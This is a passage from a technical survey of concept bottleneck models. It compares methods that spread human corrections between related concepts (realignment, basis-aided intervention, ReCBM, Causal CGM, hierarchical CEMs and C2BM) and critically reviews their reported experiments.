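Realignment changes which concepts the uncertainty policy selects. In a standard CBM, the yellow belly stays at 0.5 after someone has confirmed the crown, so the policy may well ask about the belly next. If the module has moved it to 0.9, the policy moves on to a concept that is still in doubt. The module can therefore save corrections both by fixing related concepts and by avoiding redundant questions. Singhi and colleagues can also learn the policy itself with a neural network, and, as Hoffmann and colleagues describe it, both parts can either join the training of the full model or come afterwards. (A different way to reuse a correction, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention, stores it in a memory and applies it again to similar images.)

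Singhi and colleagues designed the module to work with unmodified existing architectures. In a CEM, for example, a revised probability changes how the model mixes the "present" and "absent" vectors for that concept. But the target predictor still has to respond sensibly to the revised values. If it relies on leaked information in the exact activations, as the label-free CBM in the previous section did, a module that changes a hundred activations after one correction could do more damage than the correction alone.

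### Whether learned concept vectors contain the relations

A separate module would be unnecessary if ordinary concept models already stored usable relations between concepts. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) tested for such relations by representing each concept as a vector and checking whether related concepts, such as "yellow head" and "yellow neck", had vectors close together.

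They obtained the vectors in four ways. For a CEM, they averaged a concept's vector over the training images that contain the concept. TCAV, an older method for explaining trained networks, finds a direction that separates images with a concept from other images, much as the post-hoc CBM does. Concept2Vec learns vectors from the annotations alone, by predicting whether two concepts come from the same image. The fourth method, the label basis, requires no learning and uses a concept's column of zeros and ones in the annotations as its vector, so two concepts are close if they occur in the same images.

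To compare two sets of vectors, Raman and colleagues list each concept's $t$ nearest neighbors in both sets and compute the share that the lists have in common, with $t = 3$ for the birds. They use this score in four tests:

- Stability compares two training runs that differ only in their random seed.
- Robustness compares vectors from the original data with vectors from slightly altered data, in which 1% of the concept labels are flipped and the images contain some noise.
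- Responsiveness replaces the images and labels with random values and measures how much the neighbors change.
- Faithfulness compares the neighbors with those in a reference set, where concepts are close if they have similar effects on the predicted species.

The results on CUB were as follows, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Concept vectors | Stability | Robustness | Responsiveness | Faithfulness |
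|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| CEM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Label basis | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Chance would give an overlap of 3/111, or about 0.03. The lists of neighboring bird concepts from two runs of the same CEM therefore overlap no more than two random lists would. The high responsiveness scores mean little, because vectors that change completely with the random seed will also change completely when the data change. Part of TCAV's instability may come from Raman and colleagues comparing each concept with three others chosen at random.

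The label basis serves more as an upper bound than as a competing method. It has no random seed, so its stability is 1 by construction. Its faithfulness may also be somewhat inflated, because the reference set and ordinary distances between annotation columns share a bias. The reference set sums predictions over images instead of averaging them, which gives rare concepts similar vectors whatever they describe.

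CEMs did better on simpler data. Raman and colleagues colored handwritten digits so that each digit always had its own color. The CEM's nearest neighbor for a digit was the right color in 87% of cases, while the other three methods got every pair right. On chest x-rays, the four methods were much closer together, with faithfulness ranging from 0.41 for the CEM to 0.52 for the label basis.

CEMs do not necessarily ignore relations between concepts. A CEM's target predictor has separate weights for each concept's vector, so it can use "yellow crown" and "yellow belly" together even if the two vectors point in unrelated directions. When Raman and colleagues varied how often digit and color matched, the CEM's concept accuracy, target accuracy and accuracy after corrections all rose as the match became stronger, so the model evidently used the relation. The results for birds show that distances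 between a CEM's concept vectors are a poor way to detect such relations.

### Filling in concepts from similar ones

Raman and colleagues then used the vectors to spread corrections, in a method they call basis-aided intervention. For each uncorrected concept $j$, it finds the $q$ most similar concepts that a person has already corrected, averages their true values into $b_j$, and mixes this average with the model's own prediction:

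$$\tilde c_j = w_j\, b_j + (1 - w_j)\, \hat c_j.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the average similarity between concept $j$ and those corrected concepts. If they have little to do with concept $j$, the model's own prediction counts for most. (The formula printed in the paper gives $b_j$ the weight $1-w_j$ and adds $\hat c_j$ in full, which doesn't fit the explanation beside it.)

This requires no training beyond that of the vectors, and with the label basis it requires only counting. If 200 training images show a yellow crown and 160 of those also show a yellow belly, the estimated probability of a yellow belly given a yellow crown is 0.8. Raman and colleagues prove that such estimates approach the true frequencies as the number of images grows. But their bound on the number of images increases as the rarest combination becomes rarer, and it is infinite if two concepts never occur together. It gives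 no guarantee for concept lists like CUB's, which include many mutually exclusive colors, though counting works well for them in practice.

The update is much cruder than conditioning. Suppose a person has confirmed only a yellow crown, whose similarity to "yellow belly" is 0.7. The method then raises a predicted probability of 0.4 for "yellow belly" to 0.82, and it raises a prediction of 0.01 to 0.70 even if the belly is plainly white. Like an edge in Graph CBM, the weight is the same however clearly the picture shows the belly. The method also can't use the fact that one concept rules out another, because averaging confirmed values can only move a concept toward the values of similar ones.

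Even so, when Raman and colleagues tested the label basis on a CEM by correcting randomly chosen groups of CUB concepts, it improved species accuracy when between 20% and 80% of the 28 groups were known. Below that range there was too little to copy from, and above it there was little left to fill in. With the label basis, a model trained for 50 epochs did better than a model trained for 100 epochs did without it.

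Vectors from TCAV and from the CEM itself reduced accuracy on the birds by up to 10%. The neighbors in both sets of vectors are nearly random, so this is close to the shuffled-graph test that the evaluation of Graph CBM lacked. With the same method, model and corrections, accuracy rose or fell depending on which concepts the method treated as related. The content of the relations clearly matters, at least for basis-aided intervention.

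The evidence from other datasets is weaker. The label basis generally helped on the colored digits and on dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes, but Raman and colleagues had to limit training on both because fully trained models were already perfect. On the chest x-rays, correcting concepts did not seem to raise accuracy even without the method, so there was no gain for the method to increase.

### A module with visible relations

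Basis-aided intervention uses relations that a person can look up, but its update is crude. Realignment's update is more flexible, but it provides no list of relations. In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to combine a learned update with readable relations. They first trained a CBM to predict each concept's probability and the uncertainty of that probability. They then froze the encoder and concept predictor and trained a refinement module along with the target predictor.

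The module has three matrices, which start from statistics of the training labels. $A^{\text{co}}_{ij}$ measures how strongly concepts $i$ and $j$ tend to share the same value, $A^{\text{imp}}_{ij}$ how strongly the presence of $i$ supports $j$, and $A^{\text{exc}}_{ij}$ how strongly they exclude each other. For each concept $j$, the module adds up the evidence for and against its presence:

$$E_j^+ = \sum_i s_i\, p_i \big(A^{\text{co}}_{ij} + A^{\text{imp}}_{ij}\big), \qquad E_j^- = \sum_i s_i \Big[ (1-p_i)\big(A^{\text{co}}_{ij} + A^{\text{imp}}_{ij}\big) + A^{\text{exc}}_{ij} \max(p_i + p_j - 1,\, 0) \Big].$$

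Here $p_i$ is the current probability of concept $i$, and $s_i$ is small if that probability is uncertain or inconsistent with those of neighboring concepts. The module moves $p_j$ towards $E_j^+/(E_j^+ + E_j^-)$, by a larger amount when there is more evidence, and repeats this update five or ten times.

Suppose "red wing" is certain, "black wing" has a probability of 0.5, and the exclusion between them has strength 0.9. The evidence against a black wing is then $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. If the module's other gates pass the full update, one step lowers the probability of "black wing" from 0.5 to about 0.34, and later steps lower it further. Neither a positive edge in Graph CBM nor basis-aided intervention can do this.

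The "implication" matrix doesn't fully match logical implication. If $i$ implies $j$, then the absence of $j$ rules out $i$, but the matrix passes nothing from $j$ to $i$. It also treats the absence of $i$ as evidence against $j$, which doesn't follow from the implication. The other matrices may make up for this in practice.

Sui and colleagues tested the module by damaging the concept predictions instead of correcting them. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the predictions with either 0.5 ("missing") or the opposite value ("flipped"). They then averaged accuracy over all damage levels and three datasets: CUB, white blood cells and synthetic login records.

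| Model | Missing: concepts | Missing: target | Flipped: concepts | Flipped: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained CBM | 64.5 | 66.5 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Graph CBM | 63.2 | 60.6 | 50.1 | 18.6 |
| SCBM | 61.1 | 38.5 | 56.4 | 36.1 |
| ReCBM | 86.6 | 73.7 | 76.0 | 57.6 |

A model that recovers nothing scores 50% on flipped concepts, because its accuracy reverses as the share of flipped concepts rises from none to all. Graph CBM recovered nothing by this measure, and its target accuracy was ten points below that of a CBM with no relations. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' claim that the latent graph makes a model more robust, but it fits the earlier finding that noise in the concepts does far more harm than masking.

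However, the test favors ReCBM. It set the uncertainty of every damaged prediction to the maximum, so the module's input identified exactly which values were unreliable. A standard CBM and Graph CBM have no input for this information. ReCBM was also trained on this kind of damage, with a tenth of the concepts flipped and marked in the same way.

The experiments that removed parts of the module are more informative. On the blood cells, with half the concepts flipped, the full module classified 76.0% of cells correctly. Without the gates that limit the influence of doubtful concepts, this fell to 14.7%, close to the 13.9% without any relations between concepts. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 80.1% to 74.8%. Spreading evidence without checking whether its source is reliable can therefore make the final classification wrong even when most concepts are right. Any module that passes on a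 person's mistakes along with their corrections runs this risk.

Sui and colleagues also let a user mark a concept as unreliable without giving its value, which could suit a doctor who distrusts a reading but can't replace it. Accuracy rose as they marked more concepts, but they marked only concepts whose values had been flipped. For a yes-or-no concept, knowing that the value was flipped reveals the original prediction. Real users would also mark some correct predictions.

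### Structure during training or afterwards

These results suggest that much of the benefit doesn't require training the original model with relations between concepts. Counts from the annotations were enough to make an already trained CEM respond better to corrections, and the Gaussian that Hoffmann and colleagues added to a frozen CBM also improved its response. In their comparison, joint training still did better over the first few corrections.

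Because the update is a separate module, a user can also switch it off and change one concept alone, for example to see how the target predictor would treat a larger bird with the same beak. This is harder with Graph CBM, which mixes concepts as part of every prediction.

Realignment has no explicit representation of correlations between concepts, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. The drawback is that a doctor can't look up a relation in advance, as they could in the matrix of a global SCBM, and has to correct a concept to see which others change.

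For a single image, a program could run every possible single correction and list its effects, since 112 yes-or-no concepts allow only 224 of them. But the list would hold only for that image, and it would change after the first correction, because the module's output depends on all its inputs at once. Checking a relation between concepts across the whole dataset would mean averaging over many such lists, and removing a bad relation would mean retraining the module. By contrast, ReCBM or a global covariance has an entry for the relation that someone could inspect and try to edit.

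## Directed graphs of the model's own reasoning

The matrices in ReCBM and the global SCBM show which concepts are related, but not which one the model predicts first. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) adds that order with a model called Causal CGM, which arranges the concepts and the target in one directed graph. An arrow from "smiling" to "heavy makeup" means that the model uses the first to predict the second. Influence runs only in the direction of the arrow, whereas Graph CBM's edges pass scores both ways. Because the target is in the same graph as the concepts, a user can trace a prediction back through the intermediate concepts and change any of them.

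### From all possible arrows to a graph without loops

Training starts by allowing arrows in both directions between every pair of variables. This is circular, because the crown's prediction would need the belly's, which would need the crown's. Dominici and colleagues therefore predict everything twice. The model first makes a preliminary prediction $v'_j$ of each variable from the image, and then predicts each variable $v_i$ again from the preliminary values of the others:

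$$\hat v_i = f_i\big(\{a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}'_j\}_{j \neq i}\big), \qquad \mathbf{v}'_j = v'_j\, c_j^+ + (1-v'_j)\, c_j^-.$$

As in a CEM, the model computes two vectors from the image, $c_j^+$ for "present" and $c_j^-$ for "absent". The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much of variable $j$ reaches the predictor $f_i$, and a weight of zero means there is no arrow from $j$ to $i$.

The loss, averaged over the training images, has three terms:

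$$L = -\log p(v' \mid u) \;-\; \lambda_1 \log p\big(v \mid do(v'=v),\, u\big) \;+\; \lambda_2\, L_{\text{DAG}}(A).$$

Here $u$ stands for all the vectors computed from the image. The first term trains the preliminary predictions to match the annotations. The second trains the final predictions, with the preliminary values set to the true ones. Each step in a chain therefore learns from correct inputs, but at test time it receives predictions, so mistakes can add up along the chain.

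The third term removes loops. Training sets weights below a learned threshold to zero and penalizes the rest with

$$L_{\text{DAG}}(A) = \operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I + \tfrac{\beta}{k}\, A \circ A\big)^{k}\Big] - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of variables, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $A \circ A$ contains the squared weights. Raising a matrix to a power adds up the products of weights along paths, and the diagonal collects the paths that return to where they started. *DAG-GNN* (2019) contains a proof that an expression of this form is zero if and only if the graph has no loops. With two variables, $\beta = 1$, and weights of 0.8 one way and 0.5 the other, the penalty is $\tfrac12 \times 0.64 \times 0.25 = 0.08$. Deleting either arrow brings it to zero. A penalty doesn't guarantee that every loop disappears, so Dominici and colleagues delete the weakest arrows from any that remain.

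Each starting weight is the conditional entropy of one variable given another, which measures how uncertain the first remains once the second is known. As printed, this rule oddly gives the largest weights to pairs of variables that are least informative about each other, so either the code reverses the rule or training has to undo its effect.

At test time the model no longer needs the second set of predictions. It uses the image to predict the variables that have no incoming arrows, then predicts their children, and so on down the graph. When a user changes a variable, the model recomputes everything downstream of it.

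### Causes inside the model and causes in the world

"Causal" in the model's name refers to the model's own computation. Dominici and colleagues want to reduce causal opacity, the difficulty of seeing which of a model's intermediate conclusions lead to which others. Causal discovery, by contrast, looks for causes in the world. In their example, a model predicts lung cancer, infers from this that the patient smokes, and infers the risk of a heart attack from the smoking. The graph "lung cancer → smoking → heart attack" describes this model correctly, although in reality smoking causes lung cancer. In De Felice and colleagues' terms, such a model is causally transparent but not causally reliable.

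A graph of this kind is still useful for checking a model. Suppose a model infers income from gender, and the risk of a heart attack from income. A user who considers this unfair can see the arrow from gender to income and remove it, whether or not gender affects income in the world.

An arrow that runs against the real direction can work better for correcting predictions. In the earlier example, a reported cough should make smoking more likely, and a model with the arrow "cough → smoking" can learn this. With the realistic arrow "smoking → cough", confirming the cough leaves the prediction for smoking unchanged, because smoking is upstream. Dominici and colleagues distinguish corrections, which they call ground-truth interventions, from do-interventions, but both fix a value and recompute only what lies downstream. A correction in a Causal CGM is therefore a do-intervention that uses the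 true value. It can replace conditioning when evidence needs to travel along the arrows, but not against them.

### Accuracy and the graphs it found

Dominici and colleagues tested the model on four datasets: Checkmark, which is synthetic tabular data with four yes-or-no variables; a version of dSprites with hearts and squares; CelebA faces with twelve attributes; and CIFAR-10 with automatically extracted concepts. They also trained a version of the model with a fixed graph, which a separate causal discovery algorithm had derived from the labels, but that algorithm was too slow for CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy over all variables, concepts and target alike.

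| Model | Checkmark | dSprites | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a bottleneck | 90.2 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 94.9 |
| Standard CBM | 90.3 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| CEM | 89.1 | 99.5 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Causal CGM, fixed graph | 89.4 | 99.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Causal CGM, learned graph | 88.2 | 99.4 | 78.2 | 93.3 |

With the learned graph, accuracy is up to two points lower than a standard CBM's on the first three datasets and one point higher on CIFAR-10. This supports Dominici and colleagues' claim that the graph does little harm to accuracy, which is all they set out to show here.

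The researchers made the dSprites data themselves, so the true relations between concepts are known. A shape is large if it is a heart on the right, and red if it is a heart at the top. The target is positive if the shape is both large and red. The fixed graph matched these rules. The learned graph got the rule for the target right, but it inferred the shape from the size, which reverses the true direction. It also inferred the color from the shape alone, without using the position.

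That last rule must be incomplete. A heart is red only if it is at the top, so the shape alone doesn't determine the color, yet the model gets 99.4% of all variables right. The missing information must come from the image, through the vectors $c_j^+$ and $c_j^-$. Dominici and colleagues say that their printed rules omit a term for such information. In the learned CelebA graph, the rules for "oval face" and "slightly open mouth" are both "false", so whenever the model predicts either feature, the prediction depends on the omitted term. The graph correctly shows which nodes feed into which, but the readable rule can be a small part of what determines a prediction.

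The two CelebA graphs also differ. In the fixed graph, "wearing lipstick" leads to "attractive", and in the learned graph the arrow is reversed. In an example from Dominici and colleagues, the model predicts that if a person wore lipstick, she would become attractive and have heavy makeup. This fits the fixed graph. In the learned graph, nothing leads from lipstick to "attractive", so the same change would leave that attribute unchanged, although the two models are almost equally accurate. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that training can produce different graphs from the same data, and argue that this doesn't matter when the aim is to inspect a particular model. On this view, a user can compare several trained models and keep the one with the most acceptable graph, but shouldn't read its answers as facts about the effects of wearing lipstick.

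### Whether corrections spread

To test corrections, Dominici and colleagues distorted the inputs so that the models made more mistakes, corrected some concepts, and measured how much accuracy improved on the variables they had not corrected. On CelebA, the Causal CGM gained about 15 points after seven corrections. The standard CBM and the CEM gained a similar amount only after every concept had its true value.

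This way of measuring almost guarantees the result. After seven corrections, five of the twelve variables remain in the average, and four of them are concepts that a standard CBM's corrections can't change. The CBM's target accuracy would have to rise by 75 points to raise the average by 15. Once all eleven concepts are correct, the average includes only the target, so any gain in target accuracy raises the CBM's curve by the same amount.

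The results for concepts alone show more directly that corrections spread. A standard CBM gains nothing here by construction, but the Causal CGM improves, so its updates are right more often than wrong. The size of the gain is unclear because the text reports up to about 25 points, but the axis of the adjacent CelebA plot ends at about 10.

For the target alone, the Causal CGM needed three or four corrections on CelebA to match what the CEM achieved with ten and the standard CBM with eleven. Some of this advantage comes from the graph, which shows which concepts lie upstream of the target; correcting any others would not help. Dominici and colleagues also used different policies for the models, correcting the concepts with the most descendants in the Causal CGM and the worst-predicted concepts in the other two. Results with the learned graph varied a good deal between runs because the graph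 itself varied. On CIFAR-10, the standard CBM finished ahead once every concept was correct, which Dominici and colleagues attribute partly to the distorted inputs producing unusual vectors.

The Causal CGM also has an advantage over the baselines because only its training loss includes a term that rewards the model when forcing one variable has a large effect on others. This term raised the average effect from 6.9 to 17.5 points on dSprites and from 7.0 to 14.5 on Checkmark, though the effect fell slightly on CelebA. The experiments also leave out the autoregressive and stochastic CBMs, which spread corrections too, so they don't show whether a directed graph spreads corrections better than other structures.

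The last test measured how much one variable still affected another after "blocking", which means fixing the nodes between them to stop that effect. In the Causal CGM, the remaining effect was exactly zero on all four datasets, while in the standard CBM at least 97% of the effect remained. Both results follow from the designs, since fixing a node cuts its incoming arrows and a standard CBM has no intermediate nodes to fix. Even in the Causal CGM, blocking may not fully protect against bias. If a user blocks the path from gender to a decision by fixing "heavy makeup", the vector for "heavy makeup" still comes from the photograph and may still contain information about gender.

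### Rules that show how one concept determines another

In earlier graph models, an arrow shows that "pedestrian present" influences "danger in front", but not how. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*. Their model instead stores a small set of logic rules for each concept, such as "$C_3$ is true if $C_0$ is true and $C_1$ is false". For each image, a neural network chooses one of a concept's rules, and the model applies it to the predicted values of the parent concepts, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding prevents those values from carrying hidden detail. The choice of rule still depends on an unlabelled vector from the image, so a user can see which rule the model applied but not why the network chose it.

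Their model learns a position for each concept in an ordering and only allows a concept's rules to use concepts on one side of it. This makes loops impossible, so the model needs no penalty for them. They also prove that this approach can represent any graph without loops. Like Dominici and colleagues, they say they are describing the model's reasoning, not causes in the data.

Sometimes a user wants to change one concept without changing the others, as in the earlier example of the black bird that becomes larger. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that supports two kinds of intervention. A standard intervention changes only the target prediction, while a propagating intervention also updates the concepts that depend on the corrected concept.

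### Concepts and their sub-concepts

A hierarchy is a simpler directed structure, in which a narrow concept implies a broader one. For example, a picture that contains apples contains fruit. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that a CEM trained only on "contains fruit" often encodes the kind of fruit in its vectors, so in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* they build a hierarchy from annotations of the broad concepts alone.

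Concept Splitting takes a trained CEM's vectors for one concept and divides them into two groups by whether the model predicts that the concept is present in the image. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on each group to rebuild each vector from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it become its positive examples. Sub-concepts from the group where the model predicts the parent concept can be present only when the parent is, and those from the other group only when the parent is absent.

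The new labels then train a hierarchical CEM (HiCEM). It builds the parent's "present" vector by adding up the vectors of its positive sub-concepts, each weighted by its probability. The parent's own probability is

$$\hat p_i = \tfrac12\big(\hat p_i^{+} + 1 - \hat p_i^{-}\big),$$

where $\hat p_i^+$ is approximately the highest probability among the positive sub-concepts and $\hat p_i^-$ the highest among the negative ones. If apples have probability 0.9 and the likeliest negative sub-concept 0.3, the probability of fruit is 0.8. Taking the highest value works less well when the model hesitates between siblings. A blurred object that is certainly either an apple or a pear might get 0.5 for each. With 0.1 for the likeliest negative sub-concept, the probability of fruit would be only 0.7.

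Corrections follow fixed rules. When a user reports that a sub-concept is absent, the model sets that sub-concept's probability to zero. When a user reports that it is present, the model sets the probability to one, marks the parent as present and sets all the sibling sub-concepts to zero. Setting the siblings to zero suits digits, since a digit can't be both a 4 and a 5, but not fruit, since confirming the apples in a fruit salad sets the probability of pears to zero even if the salad contains them.

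### What the hierarchy adds

Hill and colleagues checked the discovered sub-concepts against human annotations held out of training. On CUB, for example, they trained on 32 broad concepts such as "the belly has a light color" and looked for the actual colors. The average concept AUC was 85% on CUB, 88% on the AwA2 animals and 93% on pairs of handwritten digits. These averages cover only sub-concepts that matched a held-out annotation with an AUC above 70%. Hill and colleagues left the others out of both the evaluation and the HiCEM's training.

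For ImageNet, which has no such annotations, 20 volunteers judged sub-concepts that CLIP had named. They accepted the name as an example of the parent concept, or as the same thing, in 68% of cases, compared with 4% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 55% of cases, compared with 1% for random images. The method clearly finds meaningful sub-concepts, but the volunteers answered "no" for 39% of the images it had labeled.

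An ordinary CEM that receives the same sub-concepts in a flat list predicts them just as accurately as the HiCEM, so that accuracy comes from the Concept Splitting labels, not the hierarchy. The flat model is also better at identifying birds, with 79% accuracy on CUB compared with 74% for the HiCEM and 76% for the original CEM.

Correcting sub-concepts raised the HiCEM's accuracy more than the flat model's on CUB and on PseudoKitchens, a set of computer-rendered kitchens in which the ingredients determine the recipe. On CUB, however, the HiCEM started five points lower, so it had more room to improve. Confirming a sub-concept also sets the values of its parent and siblings, much as correcting CUB's concepts in groups sets several at once, so the advantage may come from the fixed rules rather than from anything the model learned. Corrections to some sub-concepts had no effect or slightly lowered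 accuracy. The HiCEM and the CEM responded equally well to corrections of broad concepts.

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extended the method to a further level, so that "fruit" can lead to "apple" and then "red apple". On a new version of the kitchens dataset, the average concept AUC was 80% for ingredients and 79% for their varieties. Target accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the HiCEM's on all five datasets. Correcting some discovered concepts again had no effect or made predictions worse.

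*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) instead narrows down the answer with a decision tree that uses a few concepts at each branch. The tree matches the accuracy of flat CBMs with far fewer concepts.

The trees in a HiCEM are separate, so confirming a yellow crown lets the model infer that the crown has a light color and isn't red, but doesn't change its prediction for the belly.

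## Graphs meant to match real causes: causally reliable models

The graph in a Causal CGM describes how the model reasons, and its arrows can run against the real direction of cause and effect. De Felice and colleagues designed the causally reliable concept bottleneck model (C2BM) so that its graph would match real causes, with each concept depending on the concepts that cause it in the world. A user who sets a concept to a new value should then see roughly what the same change would do in reality.

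### Building the graph

The model needs a list of concepts, labels for them and a causal graph. Experts can supply all three, but De Felice and colleagues also describe an automatic pipeline, which finds and labels concepts much as the label-free CBM does. They needed that step for only one dataset, chest x-rays with and without a collapsed lung, because the others already had labels.

To build the graph, the pipeline first runs greedy equivalence search, an older causal discovery algorithm. The search starts with no edges, repeatedly adds the edge that most improves the graph's score on the labeled data, and then removes edges as long as that improves the score.

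Data alone often can't show which way an edge points. In the earlier example of smoking and coughing, 24% of patients both smoke and cough. That figure is 0.3 × 0.8 going from smoking to coughing and about 0.38 × 0.63 going from coughing to smoking, so the data fit both directions equally well. Some patterns do reveal a direction. If two variables are unrelated to each other but each is related to a third, the arrows should point to the third, provided there are no hidden causes. The algorithm leaves the remaining edges without a direction.

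For each of these undirected edges, the pipeline then asks a language model whether changing the first concept would change the second, whether changing the second would change the first, or whether neither causes the other. If neither does, the pipeline deletes the edge. The pipeline also retrieves documents, cuts them into overlapping passages, and includes in the prompt the five passages closest to the question. It asks every question ten times and takes the most frequent answer.

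### How much of the true graph it recovers

De Felice and colleagues checked the pipeline on five published Bayesian networks, which are directed graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable. The networks model lung disease (Asia), signaling between molecules in human cells (Sachs), car insurance risks (Insurance), patient monitoring (Alarm), and summer hail in Colorado (Hailfinder). For each network, they drew 10,000 records and counted the wrong edges in the resulting graph. The "flat" column gives the count for the graph of a standard CBM, in which every concept points directly to the target.

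| Network | True edges | Wrong edges: flat | Wrong edges: causal discovery | Wrong edges: with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model makes a large difference only on Sachs. A second measure, which gives each kind of error its own penalty, shows how the errors changed there. The smallest penalty is 0.2, for a true edge without a direction. After causal discovery, the penalties for Sachs add up to 3.4, or 17 × 0.2, so the algorithm had found all 17 connections and no false ones, but had not oriented any of them. After the language model's answers, seven errors add up to 1.83. The penalty is 0.25 for a missing edge and 0.33 for a reversed one, so six edges are missing and one is reversed. The language model therefore oriented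 ten edges correctly and deleted six real ones.

The Sachs result may overstate what the pipeline can do elsewhere. Without retrieved documents, GPT-4o left 12 wrong edges instead of 7. But De Felice and colleagues used local documents for this network because they couldn't get the relevant ones online, and these apparently included the paper that the network comes from. The language model may have been able to look up the answer. (In a later comparison, the newer GPT-5 reduced the errors to three.)

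On Hailfinder, the number of errors was the same across three language models and four prompt styles. Causal discovery had probably left few undirected edges in that graph, and the pipeline doesn't let the language model reverse existing arrows or add missing edges. The amount of data mattered much more. With 100 records instead of 10,000, the graph had 56 wrong edges.

### Equations with changing weights

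C2BM's encoder computes a separate vector $u_i$ from the input for each variable. Variables with no causes in the graph get their values directly from their vectors. Every other variable depends on a weighted sum of its parents:

$$v_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{pa}(i)} \theta_{ij}(u_i)\, v_j\Big).$$

Here $\text{pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of variable $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. A small network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}$ from $u_i$, so each input gets its own equation. A reader can see how much each parent contributed, and because the weights vary with the input, the model can represent nonlinear relations.

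The weights can also carry information that the graph doesn't show. In an example from the Asia network, the model predicts whether a patient is short of breath. The two parents of this variable in the graph are bronchitis and a variable that is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. The model gives lung cancer a probability of 0.99 yet predicts no shortness of breath, because the weight on the second parent is strongly negative for this patient.

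Lung cancer makes breathlessness more likely, both in the Asia network and in medicine, so this weight can't represent its causal effect. The input probably contained signs that this patient wasn't short of breath, and the network produced a weight to match. Taken literally, the equation implies that the patient would be more likely to be short of breath without the cancer. De Felice and colleagues argue that the right graph and approximate outcomes are enough for reliable interventions, and they don't claim to recover the true equations. But in this case the approximation gets the direction of the effect wrong.

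Because of the same flexibility, accuracy is weak evidence about the graph. De Felice and colleagues prove that C2BM can approximate any prediction, whatever graph it uses. In their experiments, it predicted the target about as accurately as the other models did. Averaged over the concepts and the target, its accuracy was within a point of the best competitor's on eight of nine datasets and 1.7 points ahead on Hailfinder.

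They also randomly reversed, added or removed edges in the graphs. On Sachs, target accuracy was 65.1% with 5% of the edges altered and 65.0% with all of them altered. On the other four networks, it fell by at most 1.6 points between the same two levels. They describe this as robustness, but it also means that a user can't detect a wrong graph from the model's target accuracy. A wrong graph should do more harm when someone corrects concepts, which this experiment didn't test.

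### Corrections from the top down

De Felice and colleagues tested corrections by correcting variables level by level, starting at the top of the causal graph. After each level, they measured the average improvement in all the variables further down, including the target. C2BM improved more than the other models, and with fewer corrections.

This order suits C2BM, because a correction at the top can reach the most variables. As in the test of the Causal CGM, the average also includes intermediate concepts, which puts a standard CBM or CEM at a disadvantage. When De Felice and colleagues corrected one concept at a time and measured only the target, the gains were similar across models. So C2BM passes corrections on to other concepts, but there is less evidence that this makes the target prediction more accurate.

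### The colored digits

A test with colored handwritten digits shows more clearly what a causal graph can add. The target is whether the digit is odd or even, and the concepts are the digit and its color. In the training images, odd digits are green and even digits are red or blue. In the test images, even digits are green and odd digits are red or blue, so a model that relies only on color gets every answer wrong.

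Causal discovery connects color to parity because the two are strongly related in the training data. The language model then removes the edge, since recoloring a digit doesn't change whether it is odd or even. This leaves the digit as parity's only parent.

Every model, including C2BM, fails on the test images at first because the encoders learned from images in which color and parity were correlated. Once a person corrects the digit, C2BM's accuracy rises to about 90%, a larger improvement than any baseline's. The baselines' target predictors still receive the color, which now points to the wrong answer.

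The digit determines parity, so supplying the correct digit should in principle give 100% accuracy. The remaining errors probably come from the weights, which C2BM still computes from the colored image. In a version of the experiment with random colors at test time, every model starts at 50%, and correcting the digit brings C2BM to 100%.

The key fact, that color doesn't affect parity, came from the language model and documents the researchers supplied. Someone who already knew this could probably get much of the same benefit by removing color from a standard CBM's target predictor. An automatic pipeline is more useful when there are many concepts and nobody has checked each one for misleading relations.

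### The hiring example

De Felice and colleagues used CelebA photographs to imitate a biased hiring manager. They labeled people "qualified" if they were attractive or wore both heavy makeup and lipstick. They labeled qualified people "should be hired" if they had a pointy nose, which the imaginary acting role required. Attractiveness therefore affects hiring only through "qualified".

The causal concept effect is the average change in a prediction when someone forces a concept from absent to present. The table shows this effect of "attractive" on "should be hired", in percentage points, before and after the researchers fixed the value of "qualified".

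| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, linear target predictor | 12.3 | 21.9 |
| Standard CBM, nonlinear target predictor | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| CEM | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| C2BM | 25.1 | 0.0 |

As in the similar test of the Causal CGM, C2BM's zero follows from its design and applies only to the concept "attractive", not to what the photograph shows. C2BM computes the weights in its hiring equation from the photograph, so it could still favor attractive faces. One could check this by giving "qualified" and "pointy nose" the same values for everyone and comparing the predictions for attractive and unattractive people.

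### Whether corrections should only affect downstream concepts

In C2BM, as in the Causal CGM, changing a concept affects only the concepts downstream of it. This is right for a do-intervention but not for conditioning. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season influences both whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Seeing the sprinkler on is therefore evidence about the weather, but turning it on changes neither the season nor the rain.

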